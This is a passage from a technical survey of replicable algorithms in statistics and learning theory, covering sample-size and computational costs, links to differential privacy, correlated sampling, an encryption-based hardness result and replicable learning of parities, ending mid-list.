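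Some replicable algorithms can be much more robust. Suppose each block's share of heads is rounded to a randomly offset grid with spacing 0.1. Changing 1% of the tosses in every block moves each share by at most 0.01. This can change the rounded value only if a rounding border lies within about 0.01 of the true share, which happens for 20% of offsets.

In the other direction, one can make a robust estimator private by scoring answers, round its answers to a finite grid, and then make it replicable by subsampling and correlated sampling. The last step squares the sample size. For an estimator that uses 10,000 records with ε = 0.69, the formula of Bun and colleagues requires about 184 billion records to bring ρ to the order of 0.1. The final algorithm is robust, private, and replicable. Correlated sampling leaves the output distributions unchanged, so group privacy still applies. Subsampling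 n of N records lowers ε by about a factor of N/n, so the algorithm tolerates about N/n times as many changed records, which is the same fraction of the data. But group privacy averages over the seed, so the robustness guarantee does not hold against an adversary who knows the seed.

### When the teams sample different populations

A second laboratory may recruit from a slightly different population than the first did. Here δ is the TV distance between the two populations, D₁ and D₂, not a privacy parameter. By the coupling form of TV distance, we can produce a sample from D₂ by drawing a sample from D₁ and changing each record with probability δ. A shift in the population therefore acts like an adversary who changes about a fraction δ of the records without looking at the sample.

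Bun and colleagues include a lemma about replicability in this situation. For a ρ-replicable algorithm that uses m records, the printed version states that two teams agree with probability at least (1 − δ)^(2m)·ρ. This can't be what they meant. If the populations are identical and ρ = 0.05, it promises agreement only 5% of the time, although the definition promises 95%. The last step of the proof substitutes ρ for the probability of agreement, which is at least 1 − ρ. With that corrected, the argument is sound. Both populations share a common part that contains a fraction 1 − δ of each. With probability (1 − δ)^(2m), all 2m records come from this part, and replicability on the common part then gives

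Pr[agreement] ≥ (1 − δ)^(2m)·(1 − ρ).

A simpler argument usually gives a better bound. Couple the second team's sample with a sample from D₁ so that the two are identical with probability (1 − δ)^m. If they are identical, the second team gets the output it would have had with data from D₁, and that output differs from the first team's with probability at most ρ. Adding the two ways to fail gives

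Pr[agreement] ≥ (1 − δ)^m − ρ.

For ρ = 0.05, this is the better of the two when (1 − δ)^m exceeds about 0.053. The table uses ρ = 0.05 and m = 1,000.

| TV distance between populations | Lemma as printed | Lemma with 1 − ρ | Simpler argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | about 0 | about 0 | none |

All these bounds get worse as the samples grow, because they rely on the shift affecting no record in the sample. This is reasonable for a general algorithm, since more data make it easier to detect that the populations differ. Bun and colleagues note that their bound may not be tight for particular algorithms or populations.

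A robust estimator can do far better than the general bounds. Suppose two teams each measure 10,000 heights and round the sample median to a shared random grid with 5 cm spacing. If both sample a population with mean 170 cm, their medians differ by about 0.14 cm on average, so they round to different values 2.8% of the time. If the second team's population is instead 0.25 cm taller, the TV distance is about 0.01. The general bounds are then useless, because (1 − δ)^m is about 10⁻⁴⁴. But the medians still differ by only about 0.26 cm on average, and the rounded answers disagree about 5% of the time.

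### Close answers and identical answers

The random grid is necessary because two teams' robust estimates can both be within α of the truth without being identical, whereas replicability requires them to be identical with high probability. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* relaxes replicability to bring it closer to robust statistics, and for mean estimation it requires only that the two answers be close.

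Even with the grid, the rounded median isn't replicable for every population. If half the people are about 150 cm tall, half are about 190 cm, and nobody is in between, the sample median is about equally likely to land in either group. It isn't robust on this population either, since a few changed records can move it by about 40 cm. Impagliazzo and colleagues needed a special algorithm for a replicable median. It divides the data into subsamples, finds an approximate median of each, and works recursively from these medians. It returns an approximate median, a value close to the middle in rank but not necessarily in centimetres.

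For the original population of heights, the sample median is robust without any such precautions, but two samples rarely have the same median. If two teams each sample 10,000 people and record heights to the nearest millimetre, their medians match about 22% of the time. With unlimited precision, the medians would almost surely differ.

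## What replicability costs in data

Turning a private algorithm into a replicable one roughly squares the sample size, while turning a replicable algorithm into a private one with the private vote requires far less additional data. Bun and colleagues proved that the squaring is unavoidable in general by finding a problem for which the best replicable algorithm needs about the square of the number of samples that the best private one needs.

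### Ten thousand coins at once

The problem is to estimate the probability of heads for each of d coins, with every estimate within a fixed distance, say 0.05, of the true value. Each record contains one toss of every coin, like one person's answers to d yes-or-no questions. Up to logarithmic factors, this takes log d records with no stability requirement, √d with approximate differential privacy, and d with replicability.

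Without a stability requirement, a team can report the share of heads for each coin. The chance that a given share is off by more than 0.05 falls exponentially with the number of records n, so the team needs only a few more records to handle many more coins.

To make the answers private or replicable, the team can add Gaussian noise to every share. With 10,000 coins and noise of standard deviation 0.01, all the estimates are still within 0.05 about 99% of the time. The noise must then hide whatever change in the data the definition allows:

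- Privacy allows one record to change. This moves each share by at most 1/n, and so moves the whole list of d shares by a straight-line distance of at most √d/n. That is small once n is well above √d.
- Replicability allows every record to change. This moves each share by about 1/√n and the list by about √(d/n), which is small only once n is well above d.

| Requirement | Growth with d | Records for 10,000 coins |
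|---|---|---|
| None | log d | 2,900 |
| Privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | √d | 68,000 |
| Replicability with ρ of about 0.1 | d | 3.2 billion |

To achieve replicability, the teams also have to apply correlated sampling to the noisy shares, a method that *Replicable Composition* credits to 2023 work by Amin Karbasi and co-authors. With the same noise, one coin would take about 320,000 records, and 10,000 coins would take 10,000 times as many.

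### Fingerprints of the sample

These figures describe one method, and a better one might need less data. Bun and colleagues use fingerprinting, a technique for proving lower bounds in privacy, to rule out a large improvement. It relies on the fact that accurate answers from a small sample must partly reflect that sample's chance variation.

Count heads as 1 and tails as −1, and let p_j be the average value of coin j, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. In a sample of m records, let D_j be the total for coin j minus its expected total m·p_j. If A_j is the algorithm's estimate of p_j, define

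Z = A₁D₁ + A₂D₂ + … + A_dD_d.

Z is large if the answers are positively correlated with the sample's random errors. Let Z' be the same sum, with the same answers but the errors of a fresh sample.

If the team publishes the sample averages, each coin adds 2/3 to Z on average, however large m is, so 10,000 coins give a Z of about 6,700. Z' is 0 on average, with a typical size of about 0.37·√(dm). With 100 records, that size is about 370, so anyone who knows the coins can tell whether the answers came from a given sample. With a million records, it is about 37,000, so a difference of 6,700 is hard to notice.

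The fingerprinting lemma extends this to every algorithm. For one coin with a random p, any estimate A between −1 and 1, and the sample average p̂,

E[A·D + 2|A − p̂|] ≥ 1/3.

An estimate must therefore either correlate with the sample's error or be far from the sample average. For an algorithm accurate to within 0.01 on all coins, Bun and colleagues deduce that |Z| averages at least d/10, while |Z'| averages at most 2√(dm). If the output distribution hardly depends on the sample, the two averages must be similar, so m must be at least a constant multiple of d.

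Privacy gives a weaker bound because it compares only datasets that differ in one record. An average record contributes at least d/(10m) to Z, while a record unrelated to the answers contributes an amount of order √d, positive or negative. The two contributions are similar in size once m is of order √d.

The argument does not work directly for a replicable algorithm with a constant ρ. In the fraction ρ of cases where two runs disagree, Z could be of order dm, which is enough to change its average by far more than d/10. Bun and colleagues therefore convert the replicable algorithm into a perfectly generalizing one with δ = 1/m³ and prove the bound for that, which weakens the bound for the original algorithm by logarithmic factors. The proof's constants are also small. Even for the perfectly generalizing algorithm, they only give a bound of about m ≥ d/22,000. The theorem shows how the required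 number of samples grows with d, but gives no useful minimum for 10,000 coins.

### Agnostic learning

Coins also give a lower bound for agnostic learning. The construction uses d inputs that a class can label in every possible way, each with its own coin. Each example is a random one of these inputs, labelled by a toss of its coin, so the best classifier labels every input with the more likely outcome of its coin.

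One record with a toss of each coin supplies labels for about d examples, so a replicable learner that needed far fewer than d² examples could find the coins' favoured sides from far fewer than d records. Bun and colleagues use fingerprinting again to show that no replicable algorithm can find them from so few records, even though mistakes on nearly fair coins add little to the error. Replicable agnostic learning therefore needs at least VC(H)² examples, up to logarithmic factors.

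For a class that contains all labellings of 1,000 inputs, a replicable learner needs on the order of a million examples, whereas ordinary and private learners need on the order of a thousand. This bound is for a fixed small error, and Bun and colleagues left open how it should depend on the permitted error α.

### Finite classes with a perfect classifier

Replicability adds less when some classifier in a finite class H fits the labels perfectly. Bun and colleagues give a learner for this case that needs at most a constant multiple of

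(log²|H| + log(1/(ρβ)))·log³(1/ρ)/(αρ²)

examples, where β is the failure probability. The number grows in proportion to 1/α, as it does without any stability requirement, whereas converting a private learner would give 1/α². The core of the method is a random threshold:

1. Compute the error rate of every classifier on the sample.
2. Use the seed to pick a threshold v from a list of evenly spaced values between 0 and about α/4.
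3. Use the seed to put all the classifiers in random order, and output the first one whose sample error rate is at most v.

Each team in effect chooses from its own shortlist of classifiers with error rates up to v. As in correlated sampling, the probability that they choose differently is the share of all shortlisted classifiers that are on only one list. With enough data, most of those classifiers have true error rates close to v.

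Most thresholds have relatively few classifiers nearby. A threshold is crowded if the number of classifiers near it is more than ρ/30 times the number with lower error rates. Passing a crowded threshold multiplies the number of classifiers below by at least 1 + ρ/30, and this number can't exceed |H|. For a million classifiers and ρ = 0.1, at most about 4,150 thresholds can be crowded, so if there are 332,000 thresholds, the one the seed selects is crowded at most 1.25% of the time. The full proof also has to exclude thresholds with too many classifiers slightly farther away.

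The sample must be large enough to measure error rates to within the threshold spacing, which is proportional to αρ²/log|H|. If a perfect classifier exists, only classifiers with error rates of order α matter. Their sample error rates vary by about √(α/n) rather than 1/√n, which removes a factor of 1/α from the required sample size. This learner alone needs a sample size that grows with 1/ρ⁴. Bun and colleagues reduce that to about 1/ρ² by running the learner at a fixed ρ of 0.01 with several seeds and then replicably selecting an output that keeps recurring.

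The cost in terms of |H| is less settled. Ordinary learners need about log|H|/α examples, and Larsen and colleagues proved that for some classes a replicable learner needs about (log|H|)^(3/2)/α. In their construction, the inputs are k points on each of d circles, and each classifier assigns 1 to half of every circle, starting from a point that can differ between circles. A small sample rarely contains the points that distinguish a classifier from one shifted by a single step, so a replicable learner usually gives the same output for both. Larsen and colleagues show that a group of classifiers with the same usual output must then be so large that it contains two classifiers too different for any single output to be accurate for both.

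This class also has a replicable learner that needs about (log|H|)^(3/2)/(ρα) examples, so a stronger lower bound would require a different class. Nobody knows whether such a class exists or whether the general log²|H| bound can be improved. The lower bound applies only to VC dimensions of at least 10¹¹, so it describes how the number of examples grows but not how many are needed for any class used in practice.

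### Why halving ρ takes four times the data

The number of samples needed grows as 1/ρ² because of the problem of telling two coins apart, which Impagliazzo and colleagues studied. Suppose a team must answer "low" for a coin with bias 0.45 and "high" for one with bias 0.55. With the seed fixed, the probability of answering "high" changes continuously as the bias goes from 0.45 to 0.55, so it is exactly ½ at some bias in between. Two teams sharing that seed and tossing a coin with that bias disagree half the time.

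Nearby biases are almost as bad. *Replicable Composition* gives a short proof that the probability of "high" changes with the bias at a rate of at most order √n, where n is the number of tosses. So both answers have probability above 1/3 throughout a window of biases at least of order 1/√n wide. The seed can move this window but can't shrink it below that width. If the bias is drawn at random between 0.45 and 0.55, the average probability of disagreement is therefore at least of order 1/(0.1·√n) for every seed. It follows that for some particular bias, the probability of disagreement averaged over seeds is at least this large.

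Halving the width of the window takes four times as many tosses. For example, if both teams answer "high" when more than half the tosses are heads, they disagree on average 5.6% of the time with 10,000 tosses and 2.8% of the time with 40,000.

Reducing the failure probability β can be much cheaper. *Replicable Composition* describes a method for problems where a team can check an answer approximately on fresh data. The team runs a replicable algorithm whose failure probability is about ρ and tests the answer. If the answer fails the test, the team uses an ordinary algorithm instead. This happens too rarely to affect replicability much. For estimating one average to within α, the sample size is then of order

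log(1/ρ)/(α²ρ²) + log(1/β)/α².

Ignoring constants, the first term is about 18 million when α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01. Lowering β to one in a billion adds only about 8,000.

### Replicable hypothesis tests

The factor of 1/ρ² applies to the largest sample a team might need. Hopkins, Impagliazzo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Replicability in High Dimensional Statistics* that hypothesis tests can need a much smaller sample on average. They consider a team that repeats an experiment many times and gets a p-value each time. A p-value below p₀ occurs with probability p₀ if the null hypothesis is true, and with probability at least q₀ > p₀ if the alternative is true. Each repetition is therefore like a coin toss, and the team has to decide whether the coin lands heads with probability p₀ or at least q₀.

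Up to logarithmic factors, a replicable test needs q₀/((q₀ − p₀)²ρ²) repetitions in the worst case but only q₀/((q₀ − p₀)²ρ) on average. With p₀ = 0.05, q₀ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.01, and leaving out constants, these formulas give 62,500 repetitions in the worst case and 625 on average.

A random cutoff helps explain the difference. Suppose the seed places a cutoff between p₀ and q₀, and the team stops once its data show clearly which side of it the coin's bias is on. If the bias is a distance t from the cutoff, this takes about 1/t² tosses. The cutoff is usually far from the bias, so the team can stop early. It needs the full sample only when the cutoff falls very close to the bias.

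The same result makes other statistical tests replicable. For example, if an ordinary test of whether two variables are independent is right two thirds of the time, a team can run it repeatedly on fresh data and treat each outcome as a toss of a biased coin.

Lower bounds for testing are harder to prove, because an algorithm might use irrelevant details of the data. For example, early work on testing whether all outcomes are equally likely gave a lower bound only for algorithms that ignore the outcomes' names. *Replicable Composition* recounts that Anders Aamand and co-authors removed this restriction for yes-or-no tests, and extends their result to other outputs. The algorithm uses the shared seed to rename the outcomes at random before it looks at the data. This doesn't change ρ or the sample size, so names can't help when the correct answer doesn't depend on them.

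### Tiling space to estimate a mean

For a mean with N coordinates, Hopkins and colleagues measure the error by straight-line distance. They prove that a replicable estimate with error ε, which is not a privacy parameter here, takes a number of samples of order

N²/(ε²ρ²)

for distributions with bounded covariance. Without replicability, N/ε² is enough. Bun and colleagues had asked whether a number of order N could also be enough for a replicable estimate, and this result answers no, even for Gaussian data.

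The proof generalizes the random grid. It divides space into cells of diameter ε and uses the seed to shift the whole pattern at random. Each team then reports the cell that contains its sample mean. Two teams disagree if a border runs between their means, so the best pattern has as little border as possible. In two dimensions, hexagons have about 18% less border per unit of area than squares of the same diameter. The probability of disagreement is proportional to the amount of border divided by √n, so hexagons need a third less data for the same ρ.

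The savings grow with the dimension. For cells of diameter 1, cubes have a surface area of order N^(3/2) per unit of volume, while the best patterns have order N. The sample size is proportional to the square of this surface area, so it grows as N³ for cubes and N² for the best patterns. With 100 coordinates, the sample size for cubes is 100 times larger, ignoring constant factors.

Conversely, Hopkins and colleagues show that every replicable estimator contains such a pattern. Once the seed is fixed, the true means can be grouped by the output the estimator usually gives for them. Each group must be small because the estimator is accurate, and the borders between groups must have little surface area because it is replicable. The isoperimetric inequality, by which a ball has the least surface area for its volume, limits how small the borders can be and so gives the lower bound on the number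 of samples.

### Many analyses of one dataset

Scientists usually run more than one analysis. Suppose a team runs k analyses and wants a second team to get the same answers to all of them. Each analysis is replicable with n samples at some small constant ρ. If ρ = 0.01 for each analysis and disagreements are independent, the two teams match on all 100 of 100 analyses only 37% of the time. The team could reduce each ρ by a factor of k, but this multiplies the total sample size by k², to nk².

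Bun and colleagues pointed out that one can instead make the analyses private first and then convert the result to a replicable one. Privacy parameters grow only with √k when one combines k private analyses, so a private version of the whole set needs about √k·n samples. Making it replicable squares the sample count, to n²k. In 2023 they asked whether nk samples could be enough, and *Replicable Composition* (April 2026) proved that they are when all k problems are known in advance and each has finitely many possible outputs. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the dependence on the final ρ.

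| Method | n = 1,000 and k = 20 | n = 100 and k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce each ρ separately (nk²) | 400,000 | 10 billion |
| Go through privacy (n²k) | 20 million | 100 million |
| *Replicable Composition* (nk) | 20,000 | 1 million |

The new method has three steps.

1. **Convert.** Turn each replicable algorithm into a perfectly generalizing one, whose output distribution is close to a reference that depends only on the population. For closeness ε and a tiny δ, this takes about n/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors.
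2. **Compose.** Run all k of these algorithms on the same data. Their combined ε is about √k·ε, not k·ε.
3. **Convert back.** Apply correlated sampling to the joint distribution of all k outputs, so that one shared seed determines the whole list.

The reduction in samples comes from the second step. Perfect generalization limits the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability on the team's sample and its probability under the reference. When these logarithms are added across the algorithms, they largely cancel, as in the bound on max-information. With 100 algorithms and ε = 0.01, their sum could reach 1 but is typically about 0.1. To get a final value of about ρ, each algorithm therefore needs ε of about ρ/√k, which takes nk/ρ² samples. Without the cancellation, ε would have to be ρ/k, which would bring back the factor of k². If the analyses need different amounts of data, those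 that need more get a larger ε, and the total is about the sum of their sample sizes divided by ρ².

TV-indistinguishability would seem a more natural intermediate step, since it is so close to replicability. But a bound on TV distance does not say whether the differences will cancel. Compare two cases, both with a TV distance of 0.01:

- One team's output is a fair coin toss, and the other's is a toss that lands heads with probability 0.51. After 100 independent repetitions, the TV distance is only about 0.08.
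- One team always outputs a, and the other outputs b with probability 0.01 and a otherwise. A single b gives the second team away, so after 100 repetitions the distance is 0.63.

TV-indistinguishability allows the case with the revealing b, which perfect generalization with a tiny δ rules out. *Replicable Composition* reports no bound on the combined error of TV-indistinguishable algorithms other than the sum of their individual errors.

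In general, the sample size nk can't be reduced by more than logarithmic factors. Estimating n biases replicably takes about n records. Solving k such problems together means estimating nk biases, which takes about nk records by the fingerprinting bound.

### Questions that arrive one at a time

The last step of the method uses the joint distribution of all the outputs, so the team has to know every question before it answers any. *Replicable Composition* proves that if the questions instead arrive one at a time, each with a new population and a fresh sample, the team needs about nk² samples for each question. Reducing each ρ separately achieves this, so the bound is tight up to a constant factor. In differential privacy, the √k rule doesn't require knowing the questions in advance, and it holds even when later questions depend on earlier answers.

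In the proof, the team gets a new coin with a random bias in each round and must decide whether the bias is low or high. Once the seed is fixed, each round has its own window of biases in which two runs often disagree, and whether the new coin's bias falls in that window is independent of earlier rounds. If two runs disagree with probability 5.6% in each round, as with 10,000 tosses in the example above, they disagree in at least one of 20 rounds 68% of the time. To reduce this to about 5.6%, each round needs 400 times as many tosses.

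The coins in this proof don't depend on the earlier answers. The team needs extra data because it must commit to each answer before it sees the next problem, so it can't arrange for its disagreements to occur together.

Two runs can agree on all their answers so far and still have seen different data, which may affect how they answer the next question. The proof therefore adds an imaginary run that shares the second run's history but draws a fresh sample for the current round. Because these two runs have the same history, the window argument applies to them. Whenever they disagree, at least one of them also disagrees with the first run. Each is equally likely to disagree with the first run, so the two real runs disagree at least half as often as the second and imaginary runs do.

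The lower bound assumes that the team fixes its sample size in advance. If the team can stop sampling early, Hopkins and colleagues' result on average sample sizes applies to each round. Reducing ρ by a factor of k then multiplies the average number of samples by about k instead of k², so the team needs about nk samples per question on average, even when the questions arrive one at a time.

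## What replicability costs in computation

An algorithm can need little data and still take too long to run. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, such as the number of bits in a record. Bun and colleagues point out that every step in the conversions between privacy and replicability is efficient except correlated sampling, which turns close output distributions into identical outputs. The private vote only runs the replicable algorithm on each block and counts the results. In the other direction, subsampling is quick, and the arguments about max-information and perfect generalization don't change the program.

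Correlated sampling can be slow for two reasons. First, a team has to know how likely its algorithm was to produce each candidate, and it can't always estimate this by running the algorithm. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely outputs, a team can draw one quickly but will almost never see the same one twice. Second, the team may have to go through many candidates. If the candidates are random 100-bit strings, it checks 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) on average. All the methods known to Bun and colleagues take exponential time in the worst case.

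### Encryption that anyone can re-randomize

Bun and colleagues show that no efficient method can work in general if a certain kind of public-key encryption is secure. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. When the message is a single bit, 0 and 1 each have many possible ciphertexts (encrypted messages), and the scheme picks one at random each time. If each bit had only one ciphertext, anyone could work out an encrypted bit by encrypting a 0 and checking whether the ciphertexts match. The scheme is secure if no efficient algorithm can correctly guess the bit from its ciphertext noticeably more than half the time.

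The encryption scheme in the proof must also let anyone recognize a valid ciphertext and re-randomize it. Re-randomizing means turning a ciphertext into a random ciphertext for the same bit without learning the bit.

An example is the Goldwasser–Micali scheme of 1982, whose public key consists of a number N, the product of two secret primes, and a number x that is not a square modulo either prime. To encrypt 0, the sender picks a random u that shares no factor with N and sends u² modulo N. To encrypt 1, the sender sends u²x modulo N. Multiplying a ciphertext by a random square re-randomizes it. With N = 21 and x = 5, the ciphertexts for 0 are 1, 4 and 16, and those for 1 are 5, 17 and 20. Someone who knows that 21 = 3 × 7 can easily tell the two groups apart. When N has many hundreds of digits, nobody knows an efficient way to do this on an ordinary computer without the factors.

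The validity check that Bun and colleagues give for this scheme needs a small correction. It tests only whether a number shares a factor with N, so for N = 21 it accepts 2, which belongs to neither group. Re-randomizing 2 gives 2, 8 or 11, which would break the privacy proof below. The Jacobi symbol, a standard calculation that doesn't require the factors of N, excludes such numbers.

### A task that is easy privately and hard replicably

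In the task that Bun and colleagues study, every record is a ciphertext for the same unknown bit. The algorithm knows the public key and must output any ciphertext for that bit. Without a stability requirement, it can simply output the first record. A private algorithm needs only a little more work:

1. Discard all invalid records.
2. Add 1/ε ciphertexts for 0 and 1/ε ciphertexts for 1.
3. Pick one ciphertext at random, re-randomize it and output the result.

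With 1,000 records and ε = 0.1, the algorithm adds ten ciphertexts for each bit, so it picks one for the wrong bit with probability 10/1,020, or about 1%. Re-randomizing hides which ciphertext the algorithm picked, so the output distribution depends only on the encrypted bit. Changing one record changes the number of ciphertexts for either bit by at most one. Since there are always at least ten for each bit, the probability of picking that bit changes by at most a factor of 1.1. This is less than e^0.1, so the algorithm satisfies pure differential privacy.

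Now suppose that an efficient replicable algorithm solved the same task. Anyone could use it to decrypt a ciphertext c as follows.

1. Pick a seed.
2. Encrypt a 0, re-randomize it many times to make a dataset, and run the algorithm on this dataset with the seed.
3. Re-randomize c many times to make a second dataset, and run the algorithm on it with the same seed.
4. Guess that c hides a 0 if the two outputs are identical, and a 1 if they differ.

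If c encrypts 0, the two datasets are independent samples from the same population, so the outputs differ with probability at most ρ. If c encrypts 1, the outputs can be identical only if at least one is wrong, because no ciphertext encrypts both bits. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most 2β, where β is the algorithm's failure probability. With ρ = β = 0.01, the guess is right at least 98% of the time. So if the encryption is secure, no efficient algorithm for this task can have both ρ below 1/4 and β below 1/8.

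The private algorithm gives a different ciphertext every time, so it doesn't help anyone decrypt. Yet its output distribution is identical for any two samples of the same size that hide the same bit. Correlated sampling would therefore make it replicable if a team could compute its output probabilities. But the algorithm is far more likely to output ciphertexts for the hidden bit than those for the other bit, so anyone who could compute the probability of a given ciphertext could also decrypt it.

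The task is hard only because computing time is limited. With unlimited time, a team could factor N, decrypt the records and output the smallest ciphertext for the more common bit. A shared random cutoff would handle populations that contain both bits.

### If one-way functions do not exist

Any proof that correlated sampling is hard needs some cryptographic assumption. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm, given a typical output, has a good chance of finding an input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes is a common candidate. Bun and colleagues prove that if no one-way functions exist, correlated sampling is efficient for every distribution that a program can sample from efficiently. In that case, every efficient private algorithm with finitely many outputs has an efficient replicable counterpart.

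Their method is easiest to follow when each team's distribution is uniform on the same number of outputs. Suppose the outputs are strings of 100 bits, and each team's program produces 2⁴⁰ of them with equal probability. The teams use the shared seed to pick a random hash function, which maps each string to a 50-bit code, and then to pick a random code. Each team looks for random bits that make its program produce an output with this code. This requires inverting a function that is easy to compute, which can be done efficiently if there are no one-way functions. About one code in 1,000 belongs to a possible output, so a team needs about 1,000 tries. If the teams used the seed to pick random strings instead, a team would need about 2⁶⁰ tries to get a possible output. Two possible outputs rarely share a code, so if both teams can produce the output that belongs to the code, both will find it.

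Most distributions are not uniform, so Bun and colleagues sort the outputs into levels, where probabilities within a level differ by at most a factor of 2. The seed determines a level and a matching code length. When a team finds an output, it must check that the output belongs to this level by estimating how many of the program's random strings lead to that output. The estimate uses a second hash function and the same ability to invert.

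If the levels were fixed, the method would draw two outputs in the same level equally often, even if their probabilities were 0.010 and 0.015. The seed therefore also shifts the borders between levels at random. An output halfway between two borders then falls in the higher level half the time and in the lower level otherwise, which gives it the right probability on average. The final output distribution is not exact, but running the method longer can make the error as small as desired.

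### Between the two assumptions

If re-randomizable public-key encryption exists, then some problem has an efficient private algorithm but no efficient replicable one. Such a problem can exist only if one-way functions exist. Public-key encryption requires one-way functions, but cryptographers don't know how to build it from an arbitrary one-way function. If one-way functions exist and public-key encryption doesn't, neither theorem settles whether efficient private algorithms always have efficient replicable counterparts. Bun and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2023, and Noivirt and colleagues still described it as open in May 2026.

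*On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* states that the separation holds for a class of classifiers, assuming only one-way functions. But the proof it cites uses re-randomizable encryption, and the algorithm in that proof outputs a ciphertext, not a classifier.

Nobody has proved either assumption, and cryptography relies on problems that people only suspect are hard (benwr, 2026, *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*). Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, argues that mathematics done by AI might break public-key encryption. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, describes an algorithm announced by the AI company Anthropic that could in theory solve some of the problems designed to resist quantum computers, but not the ones in current use. This algorithm doesn't break the Goldwasser–Micali scheme,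 because that scheme relies on an older problem related to factoring.

No published work appears to connect the cryptographic results of 2026 with replicability. An efficient attack on the Goldwasser–Micali scheme would remove one example, but any other secure scheme with the same properties could replace it. To make the general conversion efficient through such attacks, someone would have to show how to invert every candidate one-way function.

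### Learning from averages

The encryption task was designed to be hard, so it is weak evidence about ordinary learning problems. Many of those have efficient replicable algorithms because they can be solved with statistical queries. A statistical-query (SQ) algorithm requests estimates of population averages, such as the share of patients who smoke and have high blood pressure, and has no access to individual records. Each estimate may be off by up to a tolerance τ.

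Impagliazzo and colleagues showed that every efficient statistical query (SQ) algorithm has an efficient replicable version. For each query, two teams running the replicable version estimate the queried average from their own data and round it to a shared random grid. As long as their rounded answers match, both teams make the same next query.

Replicable algorithms can also do things that SQ algorithms can't. Suppose every record in a population is the same 64-bit string, and the task is to identify that string. A replicable algorithm needs only one record, but Impagliazzo and colleagues show that an SQ algorithm with τ = 0.01 needs at least 10 queries. The number of queries needed grows only with the length of the string, so the example doesn't show that efficient replicable algorithms can solve problems that efficient SQ algorithms can't.

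The table shows what is known about converting one kind of efficient learner into another. It combines the results collected in *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* with Noivirt and colleagues' 2026 result on parities.

| From | To | Is there an efficient conversion? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical-query | Replicable | Yes, by rounding the answers |
| Replicable | Approximately private | Yes, by the private vote |
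| Purely private | Replicable | Only partly: the known method is exponential in one measure of the class |
| Replicable | Statistical-query | No, because of parities |
| Replicable | Online | No, if one-way functions exist |
| Online | Approximately private | No, under stronger cryptographic assumptions |

The exponential term in the third row is the representation dimension, which determines whether a class has a purely private learner. For tasks in general, even a purely private algorithm cannot always be converted efficiently into a replicable one if re-randomizable encryption is secure, because the private algorithm for the encryption task is purely private.

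The fifth row is surprising because the classes learnable online are the same as those learnable replicably, namely the classes of finite Littlestone dimension. The example is a class that Avrim Blum constructed in 1994 from long sequences of labeled strings. From any string, one can efficiently compute the later strings and their labels, but not the earlier ones. A learner with a random sample can find the earliest string in the sample and compute the labels of all later strings, which make up nearly the whole population. The earliest string varies between samples, so the replicable version uses a replicable estimate of a position near the start. In online learning, an adversary can present the strings in reverse order, and no efficient learner can then predict the labels.

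*On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* examines whether online learners can be efficiently converted into replicable ones. The last row implies that they can't under the same assumptions, because if they could, the private vote would turn the resulting replicable learners into private ones.

### Parities

A parity is a classifier on d input bits that outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose d = 3 and the hidden subset contains the first and third bits. Then the inputs 110 and 011 have label 1, and 111 has label 0. To recover the subset from these examples, let zᵢ be 1 if bit i is in the subset and 0 otherwise. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the examples give the equations z₁ + z₂ = 1, z₂ + z₃ = 1 and z₁ + z₂ + z₃ = 0. Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving linear equations, finds z = (1, 0, 1) and is efficient for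 any number of bits.

SQ algorithms fail on parities because averages contain almost no information about the hidden subset. If all inputs are equally likely, any two different parities agree on exactly half of them, so a guess that gets one bit of the subset wrong matches the labels no better than any other wrong guess. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the difficulty for queries about the correlation between the labels and some function of the input, both with values between −1 and 1. The squares of that function's correlations with all 2^d parities add up to at most 1, so it can have a correlation of τ or more with at most 1/τ² of them. If the hidden parity is any of the others, 0 is an acceptable answer, and that answer rules out at most 1/τ² parities. The learner therefore needs about 2^d·τ² queries, which is about 10²⁴ for d = 100 and τ = 0.001.

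A more general theorem covers all statistical queries. It uses the SQ dimension, the largest number of nearly uncorrelated classifiers in a class. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) notes that this is 2^d for parities. Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman restate the theorem in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*: for a learner to do even slightly better than guessing, either the number of queries or 1/τ must be at least half the cube root of the SQ dimension. For parities on 100 bits, that is about 5 billion.

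Gaussian elimination is replicable if all inputs are equally likely. With 110 random examples of 100 bits, the equations have a unique solution at least 99.9% of the time, so two teams almost always find the same parity. For other populations, many parities may fit the sample, and which ones fit can depend on a few rare examples. Suppose all but one in n examples come from a subspace, a set of vectors that contains the sum of any two of its members, and the rest are all the same vector outside it. A team with n examples misses the outside vector about 37% of the time, so about 47% of the time only one of two teams sees it.

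Choosing the sample size at random doesn't solve this problem. Noivirt and colleagues construct a single population in which, for a wide range of sample sizes n, √d vectors have probability close to 1/n. For d = 100 there are ten such vectors, and two samples of size n contain the same ones only about 0.2% of the time.

*On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* made partial progress in 2024. Its method applies when a decision tree that reads only ℓ bits determines the probability of every input. Once those bits are fixed, the remaining ones are uniformly distributed, so Gaussian elimination is replicable on each branch. The teams learn the tree replicably, then solve each branch separately. The running time is polynomial if ℓ is constant but grows exponentially with ℓ. For some populations, the teams must also be able to request samples with chosen bits fixed.

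### An efficient replicable learner for parities

Noivirt and colleagues gave the first efficient replicable learner for parities that works for every population. It finds a subspace that contains nearly all the examples and ignores the rare examples outside it. To find this subspace, it divides the sample into sets by a method that Haim Kaplan and co-authors developed for private linear algebra (steps 1 and 2), and then uses a random threshold to choose among the subspaces that these sets generate (steps 3 and 4):

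1. Go through the sample and collect each vector that is not a sum of vectors already collected.
2. Remove the collected vectors from the sample, and repeat with the rest until none are left.
3. For each subspace, count how many of the collected sets generate it.
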